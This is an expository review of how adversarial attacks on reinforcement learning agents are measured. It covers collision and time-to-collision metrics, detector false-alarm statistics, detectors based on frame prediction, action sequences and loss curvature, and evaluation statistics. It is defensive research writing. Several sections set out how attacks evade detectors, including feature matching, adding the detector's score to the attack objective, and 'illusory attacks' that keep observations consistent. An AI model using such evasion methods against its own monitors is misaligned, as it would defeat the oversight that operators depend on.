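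Wu and colleagues studied an attacker that altered a car's steering to cause side collisions, but they mainly measured how far the car strayed from its planned path. This measure includes dangerous swerves that don't cause a collision. Their defence reduced the deviation under attack by up to 78%, which does not mean that it prevented 78% of collisions.

*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) reports both the collision rate and the number of attack attempts. The attacker replaces either the camera image or the numerical data, such as the car's own motion, with an older reading. Both inputs are still genuine readings, but they come from different moments. A learned policy chooses when to attack and which input to replace, within a limited number of attempts. Against a PPO driving agent in CARLA, the attack caused collisions at more than twice the rate of the strongest rival attack, with 17.8% fewer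 attempts.

The attack made fewer attempts and crashed the car sooner, so the comparison needs no weighted score. However, the earlier crashes may partly explain the lower number of attempts. If an episode ends at the first collision, crashing the car sooner leaves fewer steps in which to attack.

Not every collision during an attack is due to the attack. In training, Xiong and Chang rewarded their attacker for any collision within a set number of steps after an attack. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026), which tests false messages between connected vehicles, attributes a collision to the attack only if one of the cars is following a command based on a false message when they collide. The paper also reports the change in total collisions compared with normal traffic, which would include a pile-up among other cars a few seconds later.

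The comparison with normal traffic also matters for defences. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) found that agents attacked at every step of training drove too aggressively in all its tests, including those without an attack.

Near misses require another measure. Time to collision is an estimate, made at one moment, of how long it would take two vehicles to collide if they carried on as they are. For a car approaching another in the same lane at constant speed, it is:

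$$\text{time to collision} = \frac{\text{gap between the cars}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Time to collision is a forecast, whereas time to failure counts the steps until something has gone wrong. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker was a second car that shared false data about the position of a stopped vehicle. The victim was a conventional driving system with separate modules, not a reinforcement learning agent, and the false data led it to treat its lane as clear. In four of ten simulated cases it braked late, and the time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. In the worst case, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h when it was about 60 centimetres from the other vehicle, with a time to collision of 0.1 seconds.

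Time to collision can misrepresent danger. Two cars driving side by side at the same speed, a hand's width apart, have no closing speed and thus an infinite time to collision. Distant cars on crossing paths can have a low time to collision without much danger, and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts only vehicles close enough to interact. The time to collision with the car ahead also misses the danger that needless braking poses to whoever is driving behind. The false data caused such braking on nine of twelve clear roads.

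## Detection rate

Papers on detectors report the detection rate because the return and the collision rate don't show whether an attack was detectable. A car that detects false data in time can brake, hand over to a driver or rely on another sensor.

A detector is a program that runs alongside the agent. At each step it receives the new observation, and often earlier observations and actions. It scores how suspicious the new observation is and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

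### Flags and false alarms

Three ratios describe how well the flags match the attacks:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{attacked steps flagged}}{\text{all attacked steps}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{clean steps flagged}}{\text{all clean steps}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{attacked steps flagged}}{\text{all steps flagged}}$$

Many papers call the detection rate the true positive rate or recall, and the false-alarm rate the false positive rate. A detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags every step detects every attack. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds, and a detector that flags steps at random lies on the plot's diagonal. To compare two detectors by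 their detection rates, researchers have to set both to the same false-alarm rate.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker disturbs a share *p* of the steps, the detection rate is *D* and the false-alarm rate is *F*, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

Suppose an attacker disturbs 10 of 1,000 steps, and the detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, it flags 9.5 of the attacked steps and 49.5 of the 990 clean ones. Only 9.5 of the 59 flags, or 16%, are real. The same detector looks far better when attacks are common:

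| Share of steps attacked | Precision with 5% false alarms | Precision with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 49% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

False alarms also add up over an episode. If a detector flags 1% of clean steps and these false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a 200-step episode is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To keep that chance to 5%, the detector could flag only about one clean step in 3,900. Neighbouring observations are similar, so real false alarms probably cluster and affect fewer episodes than this. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step is a much weaker result than 1% per episode.

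### What detectors compare

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, made use of the fact that the next frame of a video game is often predictable. (The paper shares its first author with the study on choosing which steps to attack.) They trained a network to predict the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy processes both the predicted frame *x̂*ₜ and the received frame *x*ₜ, and the detector adds up the differences between the resulting action probabilities:

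$$D_t = \sum_a \big|\pi(a\mid \hat x_t) - \pi(a\mid x_t)\big|$$

If the policy would move the paddle up with a probability of 80% on the predicted frame and 10% on the received one, and down with probabilities of 10% and 80% respectively, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. The detector raises a flag when the distance exceeds a threshold.

Lin and colleagues tested their detector on DQN agents in five Atari games, using FGSM and two iterative attacks that changed no pixel by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than one grey level. They report that it compared favourably in every game with three detectors that examine one image at a time. They plot precision against detection rate, but they attacked half of the steps, which makes high precision easy to achieve, and the curves would look worse if attacks were rare.

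They also counted an attack as something to detect only if it changed the agent's action, because including failed attempts might have made the results look unreasonably good. Missing a harmless attack is usually acceptable, so this choice is sensible. But it may favour a detector that compares actions, because an attack that changes the agent's action tends to change what the detector measures.

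Lin and colleagues tested the detector in Pong with the prediction network at several stages of its training, and found that it detected attacks better when the predictions were more accurate. Random events that no network can predict should therefore cause false alarms.

An attacker can prepare one fixed pattern and add it to every frame instead of computing a new disturbance each time. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that such universal perturbations could wipe out an agent's return in Breakout, Freeway and Pong while changing each pixel by at most 0.01. Applying them took about 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks. The frame-prediction defence, which can restore performance under earlier attacks, failed against universal perturbations, possibly because every frame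 the prediction network receives contains the pattern, which may carry over into its prediction.

Tekgul and colleagues' detector, AD³ (action distribution divergence detector), examines the agent's actions. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes it as evaluating whether the sequence of past actions is feasible. For example, an attacked Pong agent might jerk its paddle back and forth in a way it never does in a normal game. Tekgul and colleagues claim that AD³ detects all the perturbation attacks on such policies known at the time, including their own. However, a detector that evaluates sequences needs several actions before it can reliably flag an attack, and a brief attack may have done its damage by then.

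Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, instead measure how the network's loss curves around the received observation. Let *a*\* be the action the policy prefers for an observation *s*, and let *J* be the negative logarithm of that action's probability. The detector takes a small step η in the direction that raises *J* and compares the actual loss there with a straight-line forecast:

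$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - \big[J(s) + \nabla_s J(s)\cdot\eta\big]$$

𝓛 is zero when the loss rises in a straight line and negative when it bends downwards. In Atari games, 𝓛 was generally negative for clean observations and clearly larger for attacked ones.

The explanation is that attackers find their disturbances by searching near the true observation for a point where some loss is low. At such a point, the loss cannot bend sharply downwards in any direction, because the search could then have continued in that direction. Training imposes no such limit on clean observations, because it adjusts the network's weights over many states and does not change the pixels. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove a version of this argument for an attacker who reaches an exact local minimum. They note that real attacks do not always reach one, but all six attacks they tried raised 𝓛 as predicted.

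Their detector raises a flag when 𝓛 is too many standard deviations from its average in a clean run. These are its detection rates over seven Atari games, with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Attack | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.4% | 100% |
| FGSM in several steps with momentum | 91.0% | 100% |
| The same with Nesterov momentum | 86.5% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 86.0% | 99.6% |
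| Carlini and Wagner | 71.3% | 98.8% |
| Elastic net | 68.7% | 94.3% |

The last three attacks search for a small change just large enough to alter the agent's action, and they were generally harder to detect than FGSM, which always uses its full perturbation budget. Testing only FGSM would have made the detector look nearly perfect. The choice of attack mattered even more for a detector borrowed from image classification, which caught 91% of FGSM attacks on Robotank but only 3% of Carlini and Wagner's.

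### Attackers who know the detector

These rates all come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Lin and colleagues tested no other kind, and they describe defending against an attacker who knows about the detector as an open problem. They argue, however, that an attacker who wants to corrupt the predicted frame has to start several steps early, and that the additional disturbances should make the attack easier to spot. The attacker could also try to make the prediction network output a frame that fools the policy, but Lin and colleagues knew of no prediction network that could produce one.

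The first argument is less convincing against universal perturbations, because an attacker who has prepared the pattern can add it to every frame with almost no further computation. The extra attacked steps help the defender only if the detector can still recognise them.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested attackers who knew their detector. They began with feature matching, which makes the network's outputs for an attacked observation resemble its outputs for a clean one with a different preferred action. This cut the detection rate of the borrowed image detector to between 0.6% and 1.6%, about what random flagging would achieve. Their own detector still caught 86% to 99% of the attacks, so an attack designed for evasion is not always a severe test. In three of the six games, it caught a larger share of these attacks than of Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack, which is not designed to evade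 detection.

They then built a stronger attack by adding 𝓛 to the quantity that Carlini and Wagner's method minimises. The average detection rate over the seven games fell from 86% to 63%. It fell from 94.5% to 44.5% in Alien and from 72.3% to 38.1% in Seaquest, but only from 71.3% to 65.7% in Robotank.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen reply that the better a disturbance evades the detector, the less often it makes the agent choose a worse action. They argue that this trade-off is fundamental, because searching for a harmful observation close to the true one tends to raise 𝓛.

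It is plausible that attackers must give up some impact to avoid detection, but the published rates cover only part of this trade-off. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only settings that reduced the attack's impact by at most 10%. An attacker might accept losing half the impact to be caught far less often. A plot of detection rate against remaining impact would show how much impact an attacker has to give up to reach a given detection rate.

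Even a detection rate of 38% per step may be enough to catch a long attack. If the flags were independent, five disturbed steps would produce at least one flag 91% of the time. But with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a clean 200-step episode would also produce at least one flag 87% of the time, so a single flag would be poor evidence of an attack. A better rule would combine the scores from many steps.

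### Observations that obey the rules of the task

Franzmeyer and colleagues used a detector from Haider and colleagues that is trained on clean episodes and gives each step an anomaly score. They added CUSUM, a method that adds up deviations from the normal average until the total passes a threshold, and set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of clean episodes. If false alarms were independent, this would mean about one false alarm per 10,000 steps for 300-step episodes, a hundredth of a 1% per-step rate.

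The detector caught ordinary attacks almost every time. Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that these attacks are easy to notice because the false observations do not fit together. A pole that leans left at one moment and right at the next breaks the laws of physics. They therefore looked for attacks whose observations still follow the normal pattern, and called them illusory attacks. The attacker minimises the agent's return subject to a limit ξ:

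$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, \rho_{\text{attacked}}\big) \le \xi$$

Here ρ is the probability distribution over everything the agent observes and does in an episode, with and without the attack. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. At ξ = 0, no detector that relies on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

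In the paper's simplest example, a task starts in state 1 a third of the time and in state 2 otherwise. An attacker who always swaps the two reduces the expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent then observes state 1 two thirds of the time, which would reveal the attack over many episodes. An illusory attacker always swaps state 1 but swaps state 2 only half the time. The agent still observes state 1 in a third of episodes, so the attack is undetectable, but the expected return falls only to 1/6.

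For simulated robots, Franzmeyer and colleagues used symmetry to build what they call a perfect illusory attack. The first false observation is a mirror image of the true state. The attacker then runs its own simulation from that false state, using the agent's actual actions, and shows the agent the simulated observations. In a pole-balancing task, the agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls. They also used reinforcement learning to train attackers that stay within a perturbation budget and keep the observations nearly consistent. The table gives the average return, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets. The ordinary adversary is also a trained attacker with the same budget, but it has no limit on how detectable it is.

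| Task | No attack | Ordinary adversary | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector flagged the perfect attacks about as often as clean episodes, as the theory predicts. Avoiding detection made the attack much less damaging on Hopper, where the perfect attack reduced the agent's return by only 29%, but only slightly less damaging on CartPole.

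On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 0% of attacked episodes but 3.1% of clean ones, so the attacked episodes looked more normal than the clean ones. A detector that also flagged unusually low anomaly scores might catch this attack. The attackers also had an advantage because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the limit ξ to the detector's sensitivity in each task.

The paper on illusory attacks doesn't test them against the detectors described above, but the argument for ξ = 0 applies to all of those detectors. If the observations follow the rules of the task, the predicted and received frames agree as well as they usually do. The agent also acts as it normally would on such observations, so AD³ has nothing unusual to detect. The curvature argument doesn't help either, because it assumes that the attacker searches close to the true observation, and the mirror image may be far from it.

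A perfect attack, however, requires the attacker to control everything the agent observes, simulate the task, and find a false starting point as likely as the true one. The four robot tasks have at most 17 input values, and replacing a camera's whole view on a real road would be much harder. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume the agent receives no trustworthy reward while it is working. A second sensor that the attacker cannot reach would make the attack detectable. The researchers recommend better protection for hardware and observation channels as well as better detectors.

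People may not notice these attacks either. Franzmeyer and colleagues showed ten graduate students short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and asked whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. The students said the system was different in 34% of the clean videos, 81% of those with the ordinary adversary and 32% of those with an illusory attack. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the clean and illusory-attack videos, and the false-alarm rate of 34% suggests that the task was difficult even without an attack.

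### What happens after a flag

A detector protects an agent only if its flags lead to better actions. In the first invented example, the attack reduced agent A's mean return from 80 to 49. Suppose a perfect detector recognises the disturbed observation at the first step, and A responds by staying still. A then never falls into the pit or reaches the goal, so its mean return under attack drops from 49 to 0. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad falling into the pit really is.

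False alarms also reduce the agent's return. If the detector flags 1% of clean steps, independently of each other, and A stops each time, 18% of its clean 20-step episodes end early and its mean clean return falls from 80 to about 64. This average loss is about half of what A loses in an attacked episode.

A better response to a detected attack can preserve the agent's return. When their detector raised a flag, Lin and colleagues let the agent act on the predicted frame instead of the received one. In their tests, this agent kept performing well even when they attacked a large share of the steps, while an agent that chose a random action after each flag did not.

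Replacing the observation can also reduce an agent's performance. The detector in Mohan and colleagues' 2026 benchmark substitutes the last observation it classified as clean, which lowered DQN's normalised area on LunarLander under FGSM from 0.793 to −2.018.

The detector also has to flag an attack early enough for the defender to respond. On CartPole, the agent under the ordinary adversary lasted only about nine steps. The detector flagged all of these episodes, but a flag on the ninth step would have been useless. Rules such as CUSUM make this problem worse because they reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. Franzmeyer and colleagues also give scores adjusted for detection, which count an attack as doing no damage in any episode that the detector flags. This adjustment favors the defender by assuming that the flag always comes early enough and the response always works, so ordinary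 attacks look almost harmless in those scores.

A detector with a high detection rate may still miss the attacks that do the most damage. With a smaller budget on CartPole, one attack triggered the detector in 87% of episodes but left the agent with 485 of its 500 points. The trained illusory attack triggered it in 1.5% of episodes and left the agent with 13 points. The average of the two detection rates is about 44%, although the detector missed the more damaging attack in nearly every episode.

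A paper on a detector should report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together, state whether they are per step or per episode, and give the delay between the start of an attack and the first flag. It should also report the agent's return with the detector and its response switched on, both with and without an attack. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen report no returns with their detector running, so their high detection rates don't show how much reward the detector would save. Lin and colleagues measure the return after a response, but only against attackers who don't know about the detector.

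## Averages, worst cases and sample size

Testing an agent under attack gives one return per episode, but a results table usually summarizes these returns in a single number. The choice of summary can change which agent looks better. In the invented example, agent A earned 75 in four attacked episodes and −55 in the fifth, while agent B earned 49 every time.

To define the other common summaries, sort the *N* returns from the lowest, *G*₍₁₎, to the highest, *G*₍N₎:

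$$\text{median} = G_{((N+1)/2)} \qquad\qquad \text{minimum} = G_{(1)}$$

$$\text{interquartile mean} = \frac{1}{N-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N-k} G_{(i)}, \quad k=\lfloor N/4\rfloor \qquad\qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} G_{(i)}, \quad m=\alpha N$$

The median is the middle return or, if *N* is even, the average of the two middle ones. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the returns and averages the rest. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average of the lowest fraction α of the returns. With five episodes and α = 20%, it is the single lowest return.

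| Summary | Agent A | Agent B | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 49 | 49 | tie |
| Median | 75 | 49 | A |
| Interquartile mean | 75 | 49 | A |
| Minimum | −55 | 49 | B |
| CVaR at 20% | −55 | 49 | B |
| CVaR at 40% | 10 | 49 | B |

A's median and interquartile mean would still be 75 if the pit's penalty were 5,000 points instead of 50. A's CVaR is lower than B's at every α below 100% and matches it at 100%, where CVaR is the mean of all episodes.

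Five episodes are also too few to estimate A's performance reliably. Suppose A falls into the pit in 20% of attacked episodes in the long run. A five-episode test would have a 33% chance of including no falls, in which case A would beat B on every row of the table. In 26% of tests, A would fall at least twice and its mean would be 23 or lower. Estimating A's mean to within 5 points at 95% confidence would take about 415 episodes. The minimum over 50 episodes is also not comparable with the minimum over 1,000, because extra episodes can lower a minimum but never raise it.

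### The worst attacker and the worst episode

The worst-case return defined earlier takes the worst case over attackers but the average over episodes. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the PA-AD attack, defines the strongest adversary in the same way. If the attacker that drives A into the pit one time in five is the strongest possible, A's worst-case return is 49, the same as B's. Assessing the risk of the pit also requires the minimum return or CVaR over episodes.

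Andam and colleagues recommend computing CVaR across attackers, with a small α where rare failures are unacceptable. But they summarise each attack's 1,000 episodes by the interquartile mean, which discards the worst 250. An agent that fell into a pit in 20% of its episodes could therefore get the same score as one that never fell.

Trimming can also lower an agent's score below its plain mean. On Walker2d, one of their agents scored 401 ± 2,097 under a learned attack and 6,129 without one. The standard deviation is so large that some of the attacked episodes must have scored thousands of points. If every attacked episode scored close to either 401 or 6,129, about 16% would have scored near the higher figure, and the plain mean would be about 1,300.

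### What the ± refers to

Robustness tables often contain entries such as 2,000 ± 100, and the second number can measure very different things. Suppose researchers train three agents by the same method but with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so it affects the network's initial weights and the agent's exploration. Under the strongest of five attackers, the agents average 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 over 50 episodes each, and each agent's returns have a standard deviation of 100. Under the five attackers, the middle agent averages 2,000, 2,300, 2,600, 2,900 and 3,200. All of these entries would be correct:

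| What the entry describes | Entry |
|---|---|
| Middle agent, standard deviation over episodes | 2,000 ± 100 |
| Middle agent, standard error of its mean | 2,000 ± 14 |
| All three agents, standard deviation of their means | 2,000 ± 1,000 |
| All three agents, standard error of the overall mean | 2,000 ± 577 |
| Middle agent, standard deviation over attackers | 2,600 ± 474 |

The standard deviation describes how much individual results vary, and more data does not systematically shrink it. The standard error describes how precisely the test measured the mean. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent results. The 150 episodes in the example come from only three agents, so they do not count as 150 independent results for the training method. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 67 instead of 577.

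Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper and its 2021 follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, both report the standard deviation over 50 episodes of a single agent. The follow-up's two most robust agents on Walker2d average 3,239 ± 894 and 3,219 ± 1,132 under attack. The 20-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 400 points, so the test can't show which agent is better, let alone which training method.

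The ± also leaves out differences between test set-ups. The undefended Hopper agent has a clean return of 3,167 ± 542 in both papers, so it is probably the same agent. Under random noise with the same budget, it averages 2,915 in the first paper and 2,101 in the second. The gap is over five times its standard error, so it probably comes from a change in the noise or some other part of the test rather than chance variation between episodes.

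### How many training runs are enough

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied how far results from a few training runs can be trusted. They compared ordinary training algorithms without attacks, but robustness tests have the same statistical problem.

Agarwal and colleagues' main example was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that gives an agent only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each one. Most earlier papers had used three or five training runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues did 100 runs per game for each of five algorithms and scored every run by its average return over 100 episodes. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. They then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported.

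The usual summary on this benchmark is the median over games of each game's average score. With few runs, this median varied so much that published figures were often far too high or too low. OTR had a better published score than DER, but the new runs suggest that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a reliable median needs 50 to 100 runs, more than most research groups can run. Even then, the medians from two sets of 100 runs of SPR, another of the five algorithms, could differ by 20%.

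The median is also biased when there are few runs. Suppose an agent's true scores in three games are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, so the true median is 0.3. If a test measures the last two exactly but gives either 0 or 0.4 for the first with equal probability, the median is 0.3 half the time and 0.4 the other half, which averages 0.35. For the algorithm SPR, the median shifted between 5 and 100 runs by about a third of SPR's average lead over a competitor.

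Other benchmarks had similar problems. On a set of six simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, several claimed improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of holding on a randomly chosen game.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval instead of a single figure. If an experiment were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. They compute the interval with the bootstrap, which means drawing a new sample of the same size from the results, allowing repeats, and recalculating the summary statistic. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. When there are several tasks, they resample each task's runs separately.

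They also recommend plotting the share of runs that score above each possible threshold τ. With *M* tasks, *N* runs per task and *x* for a run's score, this is:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

For a single number, they prefer the interquartile mean over all runs and tasks, because it varies less than the median and a few extreme scores can't dominate it. This suits comparisons of how well algorithms usually learn. In a robustness test, though, the extreme low scores may be the failures the test is meant to find. The plot is safer there because it keeps them. A plot of episode scores would show that 20% of A's attacked episodes end at −55.

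The bootstrap works poorly on very small samples. For A's five episodes, it gives an interval of −3 to 75 for the mean. For B's, it gives 49 to 49, because resampling five identical results always gives the same mean. For the three trained agents in the earlier example, the bootstrap interval is 1,000 to 3,000, while the interval based on Student's t-distribution, which assumes roughly normal data, is −480 to 4,480. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow, but those from ten runs worked well on Atari 100k.

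*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default but advises checking the distribution of the results, since Student's t can give a tighter interval when its assumptions hold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar guidance and dismisses a result from one seed as an anecdote. It also warns about making many comparisons at once. If a paper makes 20 independent comparisons with 95% intervals, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 64%. The Bonferroni correction, one of the remedies it lists, would widen each interval by raising its confidence level to 99.75%.

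### Which agent gets reported

Agents trained in the same way can differ so much that the choice of which one to report affects the result. Huang and colleagues keep only the policies with the best training returns, which favours skilled agents that are not necessarily the robust ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents per method with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, and reported the one with the median return under the strongest attack. They also plotted the range of results from their repeated PPO training. The follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, reports the agent with median robustness among the 21 trained and attacked for each setting.

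Reporting the median agent is much fairer than reporting the best one. If the returns of agents trained by one method follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the best of five averages about 2,580, while the median of 21 averages 2,000. But up to ten of the other 20 agents may have collapsed under attack without affecting the published figure. The clean return in the same row comes from the agent with median robustness, so it may not be typical of the method.

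The 2021 figure of 3,239 on Walker2d combines a mean over 50 episodes, a minimum over hundreds of attackers and a median over 21 agents. Using the mean over agents or the minimum over episodes instead could give a very different figure.

Agarwal and colleagues found that some papers had instead reported the maximum score reached during training or across runs. The published score for CURL, another of the five algorithms, was calculated in a similar way. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, it scored far above CURL's published result, although CURL had appeared better than DER.

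Choosing training settings can also inflate a score. Andam and colleagues searched over many settings, discarded agents that played badly without an attack, and tested the rest against 20 randomly chosen attackers. They then ran the remaining agents against the full set of attacks and selected the settings with the best robust performance. If the final results come from these same tests, they will tend to be too high, because the selected settings probably scored well partly by chance. Among ten equally good settings whose measured returns vary by chance with a standard deviation of 300, the highest return will be about 460 points too high on average. The comparison between methods may still be fair if the search covered a similar number of settings for each. Retraining the selected agents with new seeds would remove this bias.

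Picking the attacker with the lowest measured average tends to underestimate the agent's score against that attacker. Suppose 200 attackers are equally strong and each faces the agent for 50 episodes, with a standard deviation of 500 points between episode scores. The lowest of the 200 averages will typically be about 190 points below the true average. Running that attacker again on new episodes would give an unbiased estimate of the agent's average score against it.

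### No failures in 50 episodes

Failure rates need more episodes than most tables provide, especially when no failures occur. If an agent fails in a share *p* of episodes and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* episodes is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The upper 95% confidence limit on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/N}$$

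For *N* = 50, this gives 5.8%, and the approximation 3/*N* gives 6%. One of Zhang and colleagues' agents got a perfect score in Pong under ten-step PGD, but over only 50 games. At 95% confidence, the agent could still lose at least one point in up to 5.8% of games against the same attack. In the driving study by Wu and colleagues, agents that had no collisions in 30 runs without an attack could still have a collision rate of up to 9.5%.

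To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, the formula has to be solved for *N*:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in less than 1% of episodes, evaluators must run 299 independent episodes without a failure. If the agent fails once, they need 473 episodes in total. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995 episodes without a failure.

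The limit for agent B is 45%, because it completed only five episodes. The data do not rule out that B falls into the pit more often than A, even though B looks safer in the table at the start of this section.

Comparing failure rates also requires large samples. If one agent fails in 10 of 50 episodes and another in 15 of 50, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 points. Either agent could therefore be the more robust one.

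These calculations assume that the episodes are independent. If the game, the agent and the attack are deterministic and every episode starts from the same state, 50 episodes contain no more information than one. Varying the starting state solves this problem, but the result still applies only to the agent and attacker tested.

The same formula applies to training runs. If none of 21 agents trained by a method collapses under attack, up to 13% of future agents trained that way might still do so. The formula does not work for attackers, because a real attacker is not a random draw from the ones researchers tried.

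## How the choice of attack changes the score

The return under any one attack is only an upper bound on a policy's worst-case return, because a stronger attack may exist. If researchers test a policy π against *K* attackers, ν₁ to ν_K, all with the same budget, the bound is the lowest average return that any of them achieved:

$$G_{\text{worst}}(\pi) \;\le\; \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu_k}[\,G\,]$$

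A low figure shows that the agent is vulnerable, while a high one may only show that the attackers were poor.

### Attacks that plan one step at a time

Sun and colleagues sort the older attacks by what each tries to achieve at a single step. Huang and colleagues' attack makes the agent's preferred action less likely. An attack from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper pushes the action probabilities as far as possible from their usual values. Pattanaik and colleagues (2018) instead steer the agent towards the action with the lowest expected return:

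$$\tilde s_t = \arg\min_{\tilde s \in B(s_t)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, Q^{\pi}(s_t, a)$$

*Q*^π(*s*, *a*) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy undisturbed. Pattanaik and colleagues take these values from the agent's own network. Robust SARSA, also from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, minimises the same sum but trains a separate, more stable network to estimate *Q*, so it also works on PPO agents, which do not estimate the return of individual actions.

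The *Q* values do include future rewards, but only those the agent would earn if the attack stopped after the current step. Suppose an agent has to choose between two rooms. In the left room it normally earns 90, but an attacker can reduce this to 10. In the right room it normally earns 60, and at least 50 under attack. All of the attacks above push the agent into the right room, where it earns 50, because it prefers the left room and would earn more there without further attacks. A better attacker lets the agent enter the left room and attacks it there, reducing its earnings to 10.

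Sun and colleagues use small tasks like this one to prove that such attacks can miss the worst case even if they solve each step's problem perfectly. The better attack may also change fewer actions, since it doesn't change the choice of room.

### Attackers that learn

Researchers can train the attacker by reinforcement learning so that it accounts for later steps. In SA-RL, from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, the attacker receives the true state at each step and outputs a false observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. It needs no access to the agent's network, but it has to learn to produce a whole observation, which is 11 numbers for Hopper, 111 for the four-legged Ant and 28,224 pixel values for a typical Atari agent.

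PA-AD makes the problem smaller by splitting the attacker into two parts. The part that learns, called the director, only chooses which action to push the agent towards or, for a stochastic policy, how to shift the action probabilities. The actor then uses the gradient of the agent's network to compute a false observation that has this effect. In Atari games, the director has at most 18 actions to choose from when the agent is deterministic. However, the attacker needs full access to the agent's network.

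In theory, the best possible SA-RL attacker is the strongest attacker within the budget, and Sun and colleagues prove the same for PA-AD. For stochastic policies, however, their code solves an easier version of the actor's problem, for which this guarantee may not hold. Training can also fail to find the best attacker. In MountainCar, where the lowest possible return is −200, PA-AD reduced an agent's return to −199.45, while SA-RL reduced it only to −128 with the same number of training steps.

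Sun and colleagues ran the attacks on undefended PPO agents, using the same budget for every attack on a task. These are the mean returns over 50 episodes:

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Largest change in the action | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust SARSA | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
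| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

The Hopper agent keeps 66% of its clean return under random noise and 5% under PA-AD. The attacks rank in nearly the same order on every task, but SA-RL is stronger than PA-AD on HalfCheetah. Search effort also differed, with the PA-AD figures coming from the strongest of 50 trained attackers and the Robust SARSA figures from the strongest of 30.

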